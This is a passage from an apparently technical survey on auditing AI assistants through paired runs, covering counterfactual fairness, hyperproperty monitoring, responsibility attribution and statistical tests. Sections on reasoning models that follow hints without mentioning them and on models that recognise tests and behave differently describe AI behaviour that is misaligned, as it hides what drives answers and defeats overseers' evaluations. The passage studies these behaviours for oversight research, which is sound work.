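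- Two alternatives may be impossible to rank. The elevator could have moved up twice in a row if its second move had been different, or if its fourth had. Neither set of changes contains the other. In the first case it reaches the top after two moves, and in the second it does not. Applied without change, Lewis's definition would accept "If it had moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top after two moves", because one of these alternatives is enough. Finkbeiner and Siber add a stricter "would" that has to hold whichever way one departs from the actual run.

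A formula in this logic is true or false of a single trace, given a fixed set of alternatives that the researchers call the universe. The traces on which a "would" statement is true then form a set, which makes the statement a trace property. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the two machines, because there the alternatives changed with the system. A reviewer who knows all the alternatives can judge "would have acted the same" from a single log, but the single-trace argument was about a reviewer who doesn't know them.

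Causality can also be used to explain known violations. Given a set of traces that together violate a HyperLTL formula, *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) aims to find which events on which traces caused the violation. For runs A and B of the scheduling assistant, the confidential entry in run B would be a natural candidate.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues apply the intervention reading to decisions about people. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with protected trait a and other attributes x, the probabilities of its possible decisions would be the same had the trait been a′. Formally, with Ŷ for the decision, A for the trait, X for the other attributes and U for the background variables,

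P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every possible value a′ of the trait. The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention sets the trait to a′.

One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars more than others do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To put numbers on this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let X = U + A be a score for liking red cars. A member of the group has a score of 3. Working out the counterfactual takes three steps:

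1. **Abduction:** infer the background from the evidence. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. **Action:** set A to 0.
3. **Prediction:** recompute what depends on A. The score becomes 2 + 0 = 2.

An insurer that ignores ethnic origin and bases the premium on X would charge this driver for a score of 3. It would have charged for a score of 2 if the driver had not belonged to the group, so the premium is unfair by this definition. A premium based on X − A uses ethnic origin explicitly and is fair, because X − A is 2 in both cases.

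*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives a different informal version, in which a loan decision stays the same if the applicant's race or gender changes and "all other attributes remain constant". This reverses both verdicts for the red cars. With the score held at 3, the premium based on X does not change, so it passes. The premium based on X − A goes from 2 to 3, so it fails. Testing a program by editing one field of an application also holds everything else constant, so it shows whether the program reacts to that field but misses the trait's effects on the rest of the file.

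Kusner and colleagues also warn against treating two similar people as each other's counterfactuals. A driver from outside the group with the same score of 3 has an aggressiveness of 3, not 2. The equal-treatment formula from the previous section would compare these two drivers, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each driver with a counterfactual version of that same driver.

No amount of data on decisions can settle such a comparison without assumptions about causes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to equal rates across groups, because counterfactually fair algorithms have equal rates and simple changes can make algorithms with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replies that two causal models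 can make the same predictions for all observations and experiments but differ on which predictors are counterfactually fair.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups pass an exam, and a school admits those who pass. In one causal model, a hidden talent alone decides who passes. In another, the talent that makes a person pass in one group makes them fail in the other. Both models predict a pass rate of one half in each group, even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random. Yet admission is counterfactually fair in the first model, while in the second every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

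The second model is far-fetched, but we can rule it out only with background knowledge. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a similar difficulty for the nearest-world approach, which requires first choosing which alternative worlds to consider and what makes them close. Counterfactuals are easier to study in programs than in people, since anyone with access to a program can run it again with a different input.

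### Hints that a model does not mention

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer, using paired runs of 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or information about how the answer would be graded, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young kept the random seed the same and set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word at each step.

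The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. Young measured how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint's influence, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues, whose design Young follows, had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's study, the rate also differed by type of hint, at 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

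A reader can't tell from the hinted transcript alone whether the hint changed the answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the model may have ignored it or followed it silently, and even if the reasoning does mention it, the model might have given the same answer without it. The change is visible only when the reader compares the answer with the one from the run without the hint.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgment, and in related work Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also ran the models through an online service, where repeated runs with the same seed can give different answers, so some of the answers may have changed by chance. Running each version many times would separate the hint's effect from chance. *Thought Branches* (2025) does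 this by resampling the reasoning from different points to find where a hint begins to shift the distribution of answers.

Reasoning that omits a hint may also be less misleading than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, if the hint influences the answer through the written steps. In one of its examples, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads to the hinted answer. A careful reader could notice that this step is strained and see from the log how the model reached its answer, but not what prompted the odd interpretation.

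### Cues that a run is a test

People test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use. They won't learn this if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. The requirement that the model behave the same whether or not it is being tested is relational, and "this is a test" is the input that should make no difference.

Researchers can study recognition by pairing prompts that differ only in such a cue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies that compare "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models from four families, ranging from about 7 billion to about 49 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to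 tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer of every model, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt, so guessing would give 0.5.

This figure measures recognition, and a model that recognizes a test may still behave as usual. To study behaviour, researchers trained a model to write type hints in its Python code when it treats the situation as an evaluation, and to leave them out in ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The model treats any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When the researchers steered it towards treating the situation as ordinary use, it wrote type hints less often. Because the researchers built in this difference, the experiment shows that paired conditions can reveal such a habit, but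 not how common it is. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, recognizing a test can change the behaviour of other models, though some studies find smaller effects.

One transcript from this model would contain a correct program with or without type hints, and neither would arouse suspicion because both are normal ways to write Python. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test. A single transcript shows that suspicion, but not whether the model would have acted differently without it. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the tests to be reliable.

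### Finding who was responsible by running it again

When several AI agents work together and something goes wrong, their operators may want to know which agent caused it. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) compare methods that only read the log with methods that also rerun the episode. Their system, Audita, changes or removes an agent's messages, reruns the rest of the episode and checks whether the bad outcome still occurs. It then combines the result with a list of duties, such as a rule that an agent's answer must match its working.

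Du and Chen's main experiment used three collections of 480 cases each, in which a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. They measured the total difference between the responsibility a method assigned to each agent and the correct amount. They also tested a version without reruns on 184 fixed logs from an existing benchmark, where the task was to name the agent at fault.

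| Setting | Measure | Language model reading the log | Audita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, reruns possible | Error in responsibility (lower is better) | 0.589 | 0.170, or 0.159 without access to the right answers |
| 184 fixed logs, no reruns | Share of agents correctly named (higher is better) | 0.413 to 0.511, depending on the format | 0.408 |

Audita's advantage disappears when it cannot rerun anything, but the two rows don't isolate the effect of rerunning because they use different tasks and measures. The duties also matter a great deal. With reruns but no list of duties, Audita's error on the mathematics problems was 0.408. Du and Chen defined the correct amounts of responsibility using the same theory of causation and the same kind of duties that their system uses, which favours the system.

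A second set of experiments, on simulated robot accidents, shows more clearly what can be missing from a log. In one type of accident, either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm. In another, the records are bit-for-bit identical to the first, but a lock stopped the second command from taking effect. A method that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Audita told them apart in every case because it also checks whether each command took effect.

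When two commands are each sufficient to cause the accident, rerunning the execution without one of them still produces it, so a method that tests one change at a time identifies neither as a cause. Removing both commands prevents the accident. Audita therefore assigns each command a responsibility of one half, using a rule that divides 1 by the number of events one has to change or hold fixed to show that the accident depends on the command.

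An exact rerun also requires the same model, random seeds and surroundings. Du and Chen had to process requests one at a time, because a server that handles several together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors and can change the model's output. Operators who use a model on someone else's servers usually can't control this. For these models, Audita repeats the rerun many times and estimates how much removing a message lowers the risk of the bad outcome.

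## When a monitor can reach a verdict

Operators who cannot rerun an assistant can still collect its logs as it works and compare them automatically. A monitor is a procedure that watches executions and, at each new step, reports a violation, reports satisfaction or gives no verdict. For some requirements, a monitor can never reach a verdict, however many logs it receives.

### Observations and permanent verdicts

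At any moment the monitor has an observation M, which is a finite set of finite traces, as in the definition of hypersafety. M can grow in two ways: a run in progress adds steps to its trace, or a new run begins. A verdict has to survive both kinds of growth, since an accusation that the monitor may withdraw tomorrow is of little use. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, therefore define permanent verdicts:

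- M permanently violates a formula φ if every system T with M ≤ T violates φ.
- M permanently satisfies φ if every system T with M ≤ T satisfies φ.

The logs of runs A and B together permanently violate the scheduling rule, while the log of run A alone supports neither verdict.

A formula is monitorable if every observation can be extended to one that permanently satisfies or violates it. Agrawal and Bonakdarpour proposed a definition of this kind in 2016 for HyperLTL, a logic that quantifies over traces. Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider write in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification* that the 2016 work defines monitorability separately for violation and satisfaction, and that its technique covers only formulas without quantifier alternation.

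A property is "monitorable" if a verdict always remains possible, even though the monitor may never reach one. For example, if an assistant follows the scheduling rule, its monitor will give no verdict for as long as the assistant runs.

### Universal and existential formulas

Suppose a formula has the form ∀π ∀π′. ψ, and ψ is not true of every conceivable pair of traces. Then no observation can confirm the formula, as Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) show in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*:

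1. Some pair of traces t and t′ makes ψ false.
2. Whatever the observation M, there is a system that continues every trace in M and also contains t and t′.
3. This system violates the formula, so M does not permanently satisfy it.

A monitor can only reach a verdict of violation for such a formula, so the formula is monitorable exactly when at least one observation N permanently violates it. If such an N exists, any observation M can grow into M ∪ N, which also permanently violates the formula. If no such N exists, the monitor can never reach a verdict.

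Finkbeiner and colleagues state a stricter condition, that every finite beginning of a pair of traces must have a continuation that makes ψ permanently false. This is sufficient for monitorability, but not necessary when new runs can start. The release version of the scheduling rule fails the condition because once the permitted inputs of two runs have differed, nothing those runs do later can break the rule, although a new pair could still break it. The paper also reports that deciding whether a formula without alternation is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, and so no harder than for LTL, but the proof relies on the stricter condition.

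Existential formulas, such as "at least one run offers a Friday hour", are the mirror image: logs can confirm them but never refute them.

These verdicts are final because new traces can only push the result in one direction. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea for a logic that also quantifies over sets of traces. This logic can express common knowledge. Two agents have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Suppose one agent cannot tell run 1 from run 2, the other cannot tell run 2 from run 3, and the fact is false in run 3. Then the agents do not have common knowledge of it in run 1. New traces can add more such chains but cannot break an existing one, so a monitor can report the failure immediately. For the full logic, monitoring traces one after another is undecidable.

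### A missing partner may still arrive

Formulas of the form "for all, there is" often allow neither verdict. Stucki and colleagues consider

∀π ∃π′. G match(π, π′),

where "match" compares the current state of one trace with the current state of the other. They prove that the formula is not monitorable exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- Some state does not match itself.
- For every state there is a state that it matches.

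The looser scheduling rule, under which the assistant may choose among several hours, has this form. Two states match if they have the same permitted inputs and the same offer, but only one has a confidential entry at 9 o'clock. No state matches itself, but adding or removing that entry turns any state into one that matches the original.

The proof shows that any observation M can go either way:

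1. Let T contain every conceivable trace. Each trace then has a partner, which one can build by choosing a matching state at every step. T continues every trace in M and satisfies the formula.
2. Now lengthen the traces in M until they are equally long, and add to each the same state v, chosen so that v does not match itself. Continue them in any way and add no other traces. At the step where v occurs, every trace is in state v, so no trace has a partner. This system also continues every trace in M, and it violates the formula.

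Run A, for example, needs a partner with an interview at 9 and an offer of 10. If no recorded run fits, a later one still may, and even if every recorded run has a partner, the next run may have none.

The theorem also covers the remaining cases. If every state matches itself, each trace is its own partner and every system complies. If some state matches nothing, a single log that reaches this state refutes the formula. Such a formula can still be a proper hyperproperty, contrary to what Stucki and colleagues conclude. Suppose "match" also requires that neither run mentions a reason. One log that mentions a reason then proves a breach. But a compliant system with only two runs, each the other's partner, would stop complying if it lost one of them. Removing a run can never make a system violate a trace property, so the requirement is still relational.

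### Small changes of wording

Two formulas can express nearly the same intention and differ completely in what a monitor can do with them. The scheduling rule could have read "if the permitted inputs always agree, the offers always agree":

∀π ∀π′. G (permitted inputs agree) → G (offers agree).

Suppose runs A and B are still in progress. Their permitted inputs have agreed so far, and the assistant has offered 10 o'clock in one and 11 o'clock in the other. This does not refute the formula, because at the next step 2 o'clock might become free in run A only. The permitted inputs would then differ, and the formula would put no condition on the pair.

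One can likewise continue the traces of any observation so that each receives a different sequence of permitted inputs, and the resulting system satisfies the formula. So no finite set of logs can refute the formula, and since it is universal, none can confirm it either. The release version requires the offers to agree at least until the permitted inputs differ, so it is already violated when the two offers differ, and later events cannot change that.

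Bonakdarpour and colleagues write that a monitor can detect violations of the "always" version. This is correct if the monitor can tell that no further inputs will arrive, for example because both runs have ended, but not if the runs may go on indefinitely.

| Requirement | Can finite logs refute it? | Can finite logs confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No run mentions a reason | yes, one log | no |
| Offers agree at least until the permitted inputs differ | yes, two logs | no |
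| If the permitted inputs always agree, the offers always agree | no | no |
| Any two runs eventually make the same offer | no | no |
| Some run offers a Friday hour | no | yes, one log |
| Some run never offers a Friday hour | no | no |
| Every run has a partner with a different reason | no | no |

A deadline helps a monitor reach a verdict here, as it does with liveness properties. Finkbeiner and colleagues test their monitor on a bounded version, which requires that if the inputs of two runs agree for the first n steps, their outputs agree for the first n + 3. A monitor can detect a violation from two logs of n + 3 steps. Whoever writes the rule must choose n, and a smaller n makes the rule stricter because it applies after fewer steps of matching inputs.

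### When no more runs can arrive

The results so far assume no limit on the number of runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues also study two settings with a limit. In the parallel model, a fixed number of runs start together. In the bounded sequential model, runs arrive one after another, up to a set maximum.

With a fixed set of runs, "there is" refers to a short list of candidates. Suppose an assistant makes exactly three runs, all with the same request and with 10 and 11 o'clock free:

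| Run | Entry at 9 o'clock | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary | 10 |
| B | confidential | 11 |
| D | confidential | 10 |

Under the looser scheduling rule, A and D are partners. B's partner would have to be a run with an ordinary entry and an offer of 11, and there is none. The monitor can report a violation as soon as it has seen the three offers. If a fourth run were possible, the monitor could not yet give a verdict.

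Finkbeiner and colleagues report that deciding whether an arbitrary HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete in both limited settings. Some formulas still cannot be monitored. For example, no finite observation can prove or refute a requirement that something happen infinitely often, even for one run.

Such a verdict applies to the runs in the set. It applies to the system only if the system will never make any other runs, or if more runs could not change the result. If an auditor checks a month's runs at the end of the month and finds that run B has no partner, that finding applies to that month. Secure multi-execution is a natural source of parallel traces because it runs a program once for each level of secrecy, so the number of copies is known from the start.

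If the runs have ended, the monitor can also read their traces backwards. "No reason from here on" is true at a step if no reason appears there and the same statement is true at the next step. A monitor working from the last step to the first therefore needs only the current step and the result for the step after it. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that this method takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the length of the traces. A monitor that reads forwards while the runs are in progress needs a deterministic automaton, which can take doubly exponential time in the size of the formula to construct.

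In *Monitoring Hyperproperties with Circuits*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2022) further reduce the overhead of parallel monitoring by attaching ordinary monitors to each trace and combining their verdicts with "and" and "or" gates. Each step then adds only constant overhead if the machines producing the traces share the work. In exchange, each part of a formula can refer to only one trace. A formula can require that no trace start with action a and that some trace repeat action b forever, but it can't compare the offers of two runs, so this method can't check the scheduling rule.

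### Storing and comparing past runs

An assistant's runs usually happen one after another. To check the ban on network writes after file reads, a monitor needs one bit of memory, which it can reset when each run ends. A monitor for a relational requirement has to store earlier runs, because any of them may conflict with a later one.

The sequential algorithm of Finkbeiner and colleagues works as follows for a universal formula with two trace variables:

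1. Translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads two traces side by side and stops when no continuation can satisfy it.
2. When a new run begins, start a copy of the automaton for each pair that consists of the new run and a stored run, in both orders, and one for the new run paired with itself.
3. At each step of the new run, advance all these copies.
4. If a copy detects a violation, report its two traces as evidence. Otherwise, store the new run and wait for the next.

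Ten thousand sessions form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 unordered pairs. Requirements that relate more than two runs produce far more combinations. Proving a breach of a one-bit leakage limit takes up to three traces, and 10,000 sessions form about 167 billion groups of three.

Several measures reduce the work. A preliminary analysis of the formula looks for three features:

- A **symmetric** formula gives the same result in both orders, so the monitor can skip half of the comparisons.
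- If a formula is **reflexive**, every run passes the comparison with itself, and the monitor can skip that too.
- With a **transitive** formula, if run 1 agrees with run 2 and run 2 with run 3, then run 1 agrees with run 3. For "all runs make the same offers", which is also symmetric, it is enough to store the first run and compare every later one with it.

The scheduling rule is symmetric and reflexive but not transitive. Run C, in which 10 o'clock is taken and the assistant offers 11, is compatible with both run A and run B because its free hours differ from theirs. But A and B together violate the rule, and a monitor that kept only run C for comparison would miss the violation.

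The monitor can also discard a run if another stored run imposes all of its requirements on future runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues call this dominance, and illustrate it with a conference system in which every paper must become visible to all committee members one step after an author submits it. Suppose one author submits a paper at step 2 and another submits papers at steps 2 and 3. Any committee member's run that meets the requirements from the second author's run also meets those from the first, so the monitor can discard the first author's run.

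For the scheduling rule, two finished runs with the same permitted inputs and the same offer are interchangeable. If each run receives all its permitted inputs at the start, the monitor can keep a table with one offer for each combination of permitted inputs. Checking a new run then takes one lookup instead of thousands of comparisons. But the table must grow with every new combination, because the next run might repeat any earlier combination.

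Finally, the monitor can store traces in a tree that branches only where they differ. As long as two runs are identical, the monitor needs only one copy of the automaton for both. Finkbeiner and colleagues used simulated hardware circuits to compare their tool RVHyper before and after they added this form of storage. The formula, much like the scheduling rule, required an output to stay equal in two runs until certain inputs differed.

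| Circuit | Traces | Copies of the automaton, before → after | Time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1,000 | 499,500 → 127 | 16.9 s → 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 499,500 → 32 | 14.9 s → 0.5 s |
| Counter | 1,142 | 887,902 → 22,341 | 15.6 s → 0.3 s |
| Multiplexer with internal memory | 82 | 3,704 → 1,913 | 0.14 s → 0.03 s |

The savings depend on how much the traces have in common. Circuits with a few binary signals produce many traces with identical beginnings. Conversations with an assistant usually differ from the first sentence, so a tree would probably save much less.

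Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2018), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, consider merging common endings as well as common beginnings, which turns the tree into a graph without loops. This saves space, but it can make formulas with quantifier alternation harder to check, because a small graph can contain very many traces. For example, a graph with twenty two-way branches in a row, each rejoining before the next, has 61 states and 2²⁰ traces, more than a million.

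### Gray-box monitoring

By definition, a permanent verdict must hold for every system that could have produced the logs, including systems that share nothing else with the real one. Monitoring under this definition is called black-box. Stucki and colleagues narrow the set to systems that are also possible given what we know about the real one. Monitoring is white-box if that knowledge is exact and gray-box if it is approximate.

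Suppose the operators have the code of the filter that blocks any offer of the hour right after a confidential interview. A log shows an ordinary meeting at 9 and an offer of 10. The looser rule requires a partner run with an interview at 9 and the same offer, and the code shows that no such run can occur. Together, the log and the code refute the rule, which no number of logs could do alone. The filter's code alone would not have been enough either, because the assistant behind it might never offer 10.

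An approximation is safe for this purpose if it includes every trace that the system can produce. If a run has no partner in this larger set, it has none in the real system either. The only possible error is a missed breach, which can happen when the approximation contains a partner that the real system never produces.

Stucki and colleagues call a monitor sound if it reports only verdicts that the evidence and the available knowledge guarantee, so a monitor that always reports "no verdict" is sound. A perfect monitor reports a verdict whenever the evidence and knowledge guarantee one, but sometimes no algorithm can do this. For example, a deterministic program's code determines whether it will stop. A white-box monitor, which can see the code, therefore has enough information for a verdict from the start in principle, but no algorithm can work out that verdict for every program.

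Their main example is data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that limits personal data to what a purpose requires. They study a version for programs that receive inputs from several people:

A function f is distributed data-minimal if, for every input position and every pair of different values x and y at that position, some choice of the other inputs makes f give different outputs for x and y.

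An auction that outputs the highest bid is minimal, because two different bids from one person lead to different results if everyone else bids zero. The function g(x, y) = x is not minimal, because y never affects the output and nobody should have to supply it.

Suppose the logs of g show that the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) both give output 1. Without knowledge of g, we cannot conclude that the second input is irrelevant, because later logs might show that 1 and 2 lead to different outputs when the first input is 5. Stucki and colleagues prove that logs alone can never settle the question if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Someone who knows that g ignores its second input can rule out such later logs, and then the two existing logs are enough to prove the violation. If a function is minimal and has infinitely many possible inputs, even exact knowledge of its outputs does not make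 the requirement monitorable in their model.

Logs are useful even when the program is available, because for sufficiently rich programming languages no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is minimal. The logs narrow the question to two values that the monitor has seen in the same input position. The monitor uses an automatic solver to check whether any choice of the other inputs makes the outputs for these two values differ. It reports a violation if the solver proves that none does, and gives no verdict if the solver cannot decide.

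### Matching pairs are rare

Two logs can refute the scheduling rule, but a monitor that only reads ordinary logs may never find two that match. More or better-chosen data can overcome this obstacle, unlike the one that prevents checking the looser rule.

A rough calculation shows its size. Suppose each of 10,000 sessions has the same request and one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely patterns of free hours. The expected number of pairs with the same pattern is

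49,995,000 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000045.

The expected number of matches reaches one after about 1.5 million sessions. Real calendars are more regular than this estimate assumes, so matches would be more common, but requests also vary in wording and timing. Even a matching pair reveals nothing if the reasons were the same in both runs, or if they differed but the assistant offered the same hour.

If the permitted inputs are only the ten slots of one day, they can form 1,024 patterns, and the same calculation gives about 49,000 matching pairs. An auditor can get the same effect by ignoring the other thirty slots, but this is fair only if the user did not allow the offers to depend on them. Otherwise, the monitor would flag an assistant that offered a different hour for a legitimate reason.

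Sometimes the system itself produces the matching runs. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner describe a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in the conference management system EDAS. A table of his submissions listed two as "pending", but the column for conference sessions showed "not yet assigned" for one and nothing for the other. At another conference, which had already announced its decisions, the column showed "not yet assigned" for the accepted paper and nothing for the rejected one. The table put the two pending papers side by side, with the same public status and different secret decisions, so he could compare the rows and tell that one had been accepted and the other rejected.

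For most assistants, someone has to create such a pair on purpose by rerunning a request.

### Auditing collections of logs

An auditor comparing two logs also has to know that they record everything the behaviour was allowed to depend on. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so auditors have to infer these dependencies. In one of its examples, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the revised one. If another run with the same visible inputs had no such intervention, the two emails may differ for a legitimate reason that neither log shows. A monitor that treats these runs as a matching pair would raise a false alarm, even though its logic is sound.

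*Insights Generator* (2026) presents a system for finding patterns across many agent runs. It notes that a collection of logs routinely exceeds a language model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at one time, even when each log fits. Some patterns, such as systematic differences in how an agent uses its tools, become visible only when someone analyses the logs together.

The paper illustrates this kind of finding with runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions. Of 112 runs that used Python and gave a wrong answer, 94 (84%) contained code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its work, and none of these checks found the mistake. An expert could in principle find each of the 94 failures by examining that run alone. Taken together, the runs also show how common the failure is and that cross-checking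 did not help. The percentage describes only the recorded runs, and later runs can change it, so it isn't a permanent verdict on the agent.

Suppose an auditor is searching 10,000 logs for breaches of the scheduling rule, using a language model that can read 100 logs at a time. If the auditor divides the logs into random batches of 100, two logs that together prove a breach have only about a 1% chance of landing in the same batch. Sorting the logs by permitted inputs first would work better, because it puts matching runs next to each other.

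## Agents that act at random

Suppose an auditor finds that runs A and B have the same request and free hours, but the assistant offers 10 o'clock in one and 11 o'clock in the other. The auditor can prove from the two logs that the assistant breaks rule R, but not that its offers depend on the confidential interview. An assistant that chooses between two free hours by tossing a fair coin would make different offers in half of all pairs of runs with the same request and free hours.

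Assistants built on language models are usually random in this way. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate next word, and the software uses these probabilities to pick a word at random, so the same request can lead to different offers. Nearly all such assistants would violate Rule R, including those that reveal nothing.

### Equal distributions

For agents that sample their actions, Pandey and colleagues replace R with a requirement of independence. Among runs with the same permitted inputs, the offer must carry no information about the reasons. For all permitted inputs x, every hour y and any two reasons r and r′,

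Pr(offer = y | x, r) = Pr(offer = y | x, r′).

The table compares this rule with R and with the looser rule, which only requires that the same offers be possible whatever the reason. In each case 10 and 11 o'clock are free.

| Assistant | Chance of offering 10 if the 9 o'clock entry is ordinary | Chance if it is confidential | Rule R | Same possible offers | Equal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
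| Always offers 10 | 100% | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | no | yes | yes |
| Loaded coin | 90% | 10% | no | yes | no |

The loaded coin meets the looser rule because both hours stay possible, but it still leaks the secret. If half of all such mornings contain a confidential entry, a colleague who is offered 11 can be 90% sure that this morning contains one.

Equal distributions keep the reason secret but do not stop the assistant from using it. For example, the reversing assistant, which swaps heads and tails when the entry is confidential, satisfies the rule.

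The fair coin and the loaded coin have the same set of traces, so no hyperproperty as defined so far can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the description of a system has to include its probabilities.

### Formulas with probabilities

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, describe a system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to another. Their logic quantifies over states instead of traces, because a probability belongs to all the runs that begin in a state, taken together. Write P(φ) for the probability that a run satisfies φ. For the scheduling assistant, the rule becomes

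∀σ ∀σ′. (start_σ ∧ start_σ′ ∧ permitted inputs agree) → P(F offer10_σ) = P(F offer10_σ′),

with a similar equation for every other hour.

One of their examples is a program with two threads, in which h is secret and l is public:

while h > 0 do h := h − 1; l := 2 | l := 1

A scheduler picks one of the threads at random for each step. Whatever h is, l can end as 1 or 2. It ends as 1 only if the first thread finishes before the second one runs at all. If h is 0, the first thread takes two steps, a test and an assignment, so this has probability 1/4. Each extra unit of h adds two steps and divides the probability by four. At h = 5 it is 1/4096, and someone who can run the program repeatedly learns a good deal about h from how often l is 1. (The paper attaches the figure 1/4096 to h = 1 in one sentence and mentions 5 in the next. Counting the steps gives 5.)

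Exact equality is sometimes too much to ask. Differential privacy, a promise to people who contribute data to a study, allows a limited influence instead. If D₁ and D₂ are databases that differ in one person's record, S is any set of possible results and 𝒜 is the randomized procedure that produces them, then

Pr[𝒜(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[𝒜(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0 the two distributions must be equal, and a larger ε allows them to differ more. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant tosses again and says "yes" on heads or "no" on tails. Someone who has done the activity says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3.

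An operator could set a similar allowance for the scheduling assistant. In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) measure noninterference by the largest difference in output probability between any two secrets with the same public input. The operator can then require this difference to stay below a threshold. A threshold suits language models because almost any change to what a model reads will shift its probabilities slightly.

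### Why samples never prove a breach

A model checker can compute these probabilities exactly if it has the Markov chain. Nobody has a usable one for a large language model, so an auditor has to estimate the probabilities by rerunning the assistant many times and counting how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose the auditor runs the same request a hundred times with an ordinary entry at 9 and a hundred times with a confidential one. The fair coin could produce any list of two hundred offers of 10 or 11, so a compliant assistant could have produced whatever the auditor sees. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) states the general result that if the distributions share their support, meaning that the same outputs are possible under each, no finite number of runs proves that they differ. The requirement is therefore not k-safety for any k.

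Samples cannot prove compliance either, because the two rates might differ by too little for a given sample to reveal. Pandey and colleagues prove that for every sample size there are two agents, one compliant and one not, whose samples look almost the same statistically.

Repeated runs can still give overwhelming evidence that the offer depends on the entry. Suppose twenty runs with an ordinary entry all produce offers of 10, and twenty with a confidential entry all produce offers of 11. If the assistant offers 10 with the same probability p in both cases, the chance of this result is p²⁰(1 − p)²⁰, which is below one in a trillion even at its maximum, where p = 1/2.

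Xu adds that one run per condition is enough if the agent always gives one answer in the first condition and a different answer in the second. But this counts as proof only if the auditor already knows that the agent does not choose at random, since an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between 10 and 11 would also give one of each quite often.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the assistant offers 10 o'clock in 50% of runs when the 9 o'clock entry is ordinary and in 60% when it is confidential. An auditor who does not know these rates wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the rates are equal (5% significance) and detects the difference at least 80% of the time if they are 50% and 60% (80% power).

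1. After n runs in each condition, the difference between the two observed rates typically misses the true difference by about √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n) = √(0.49/n). This is its standard error.
2. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor ignores differences of less than 1.96 standard errors.
3. For the observed difference to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So 0.1 = 2.8 × √(0.49/n), which gives n ≈ 384.

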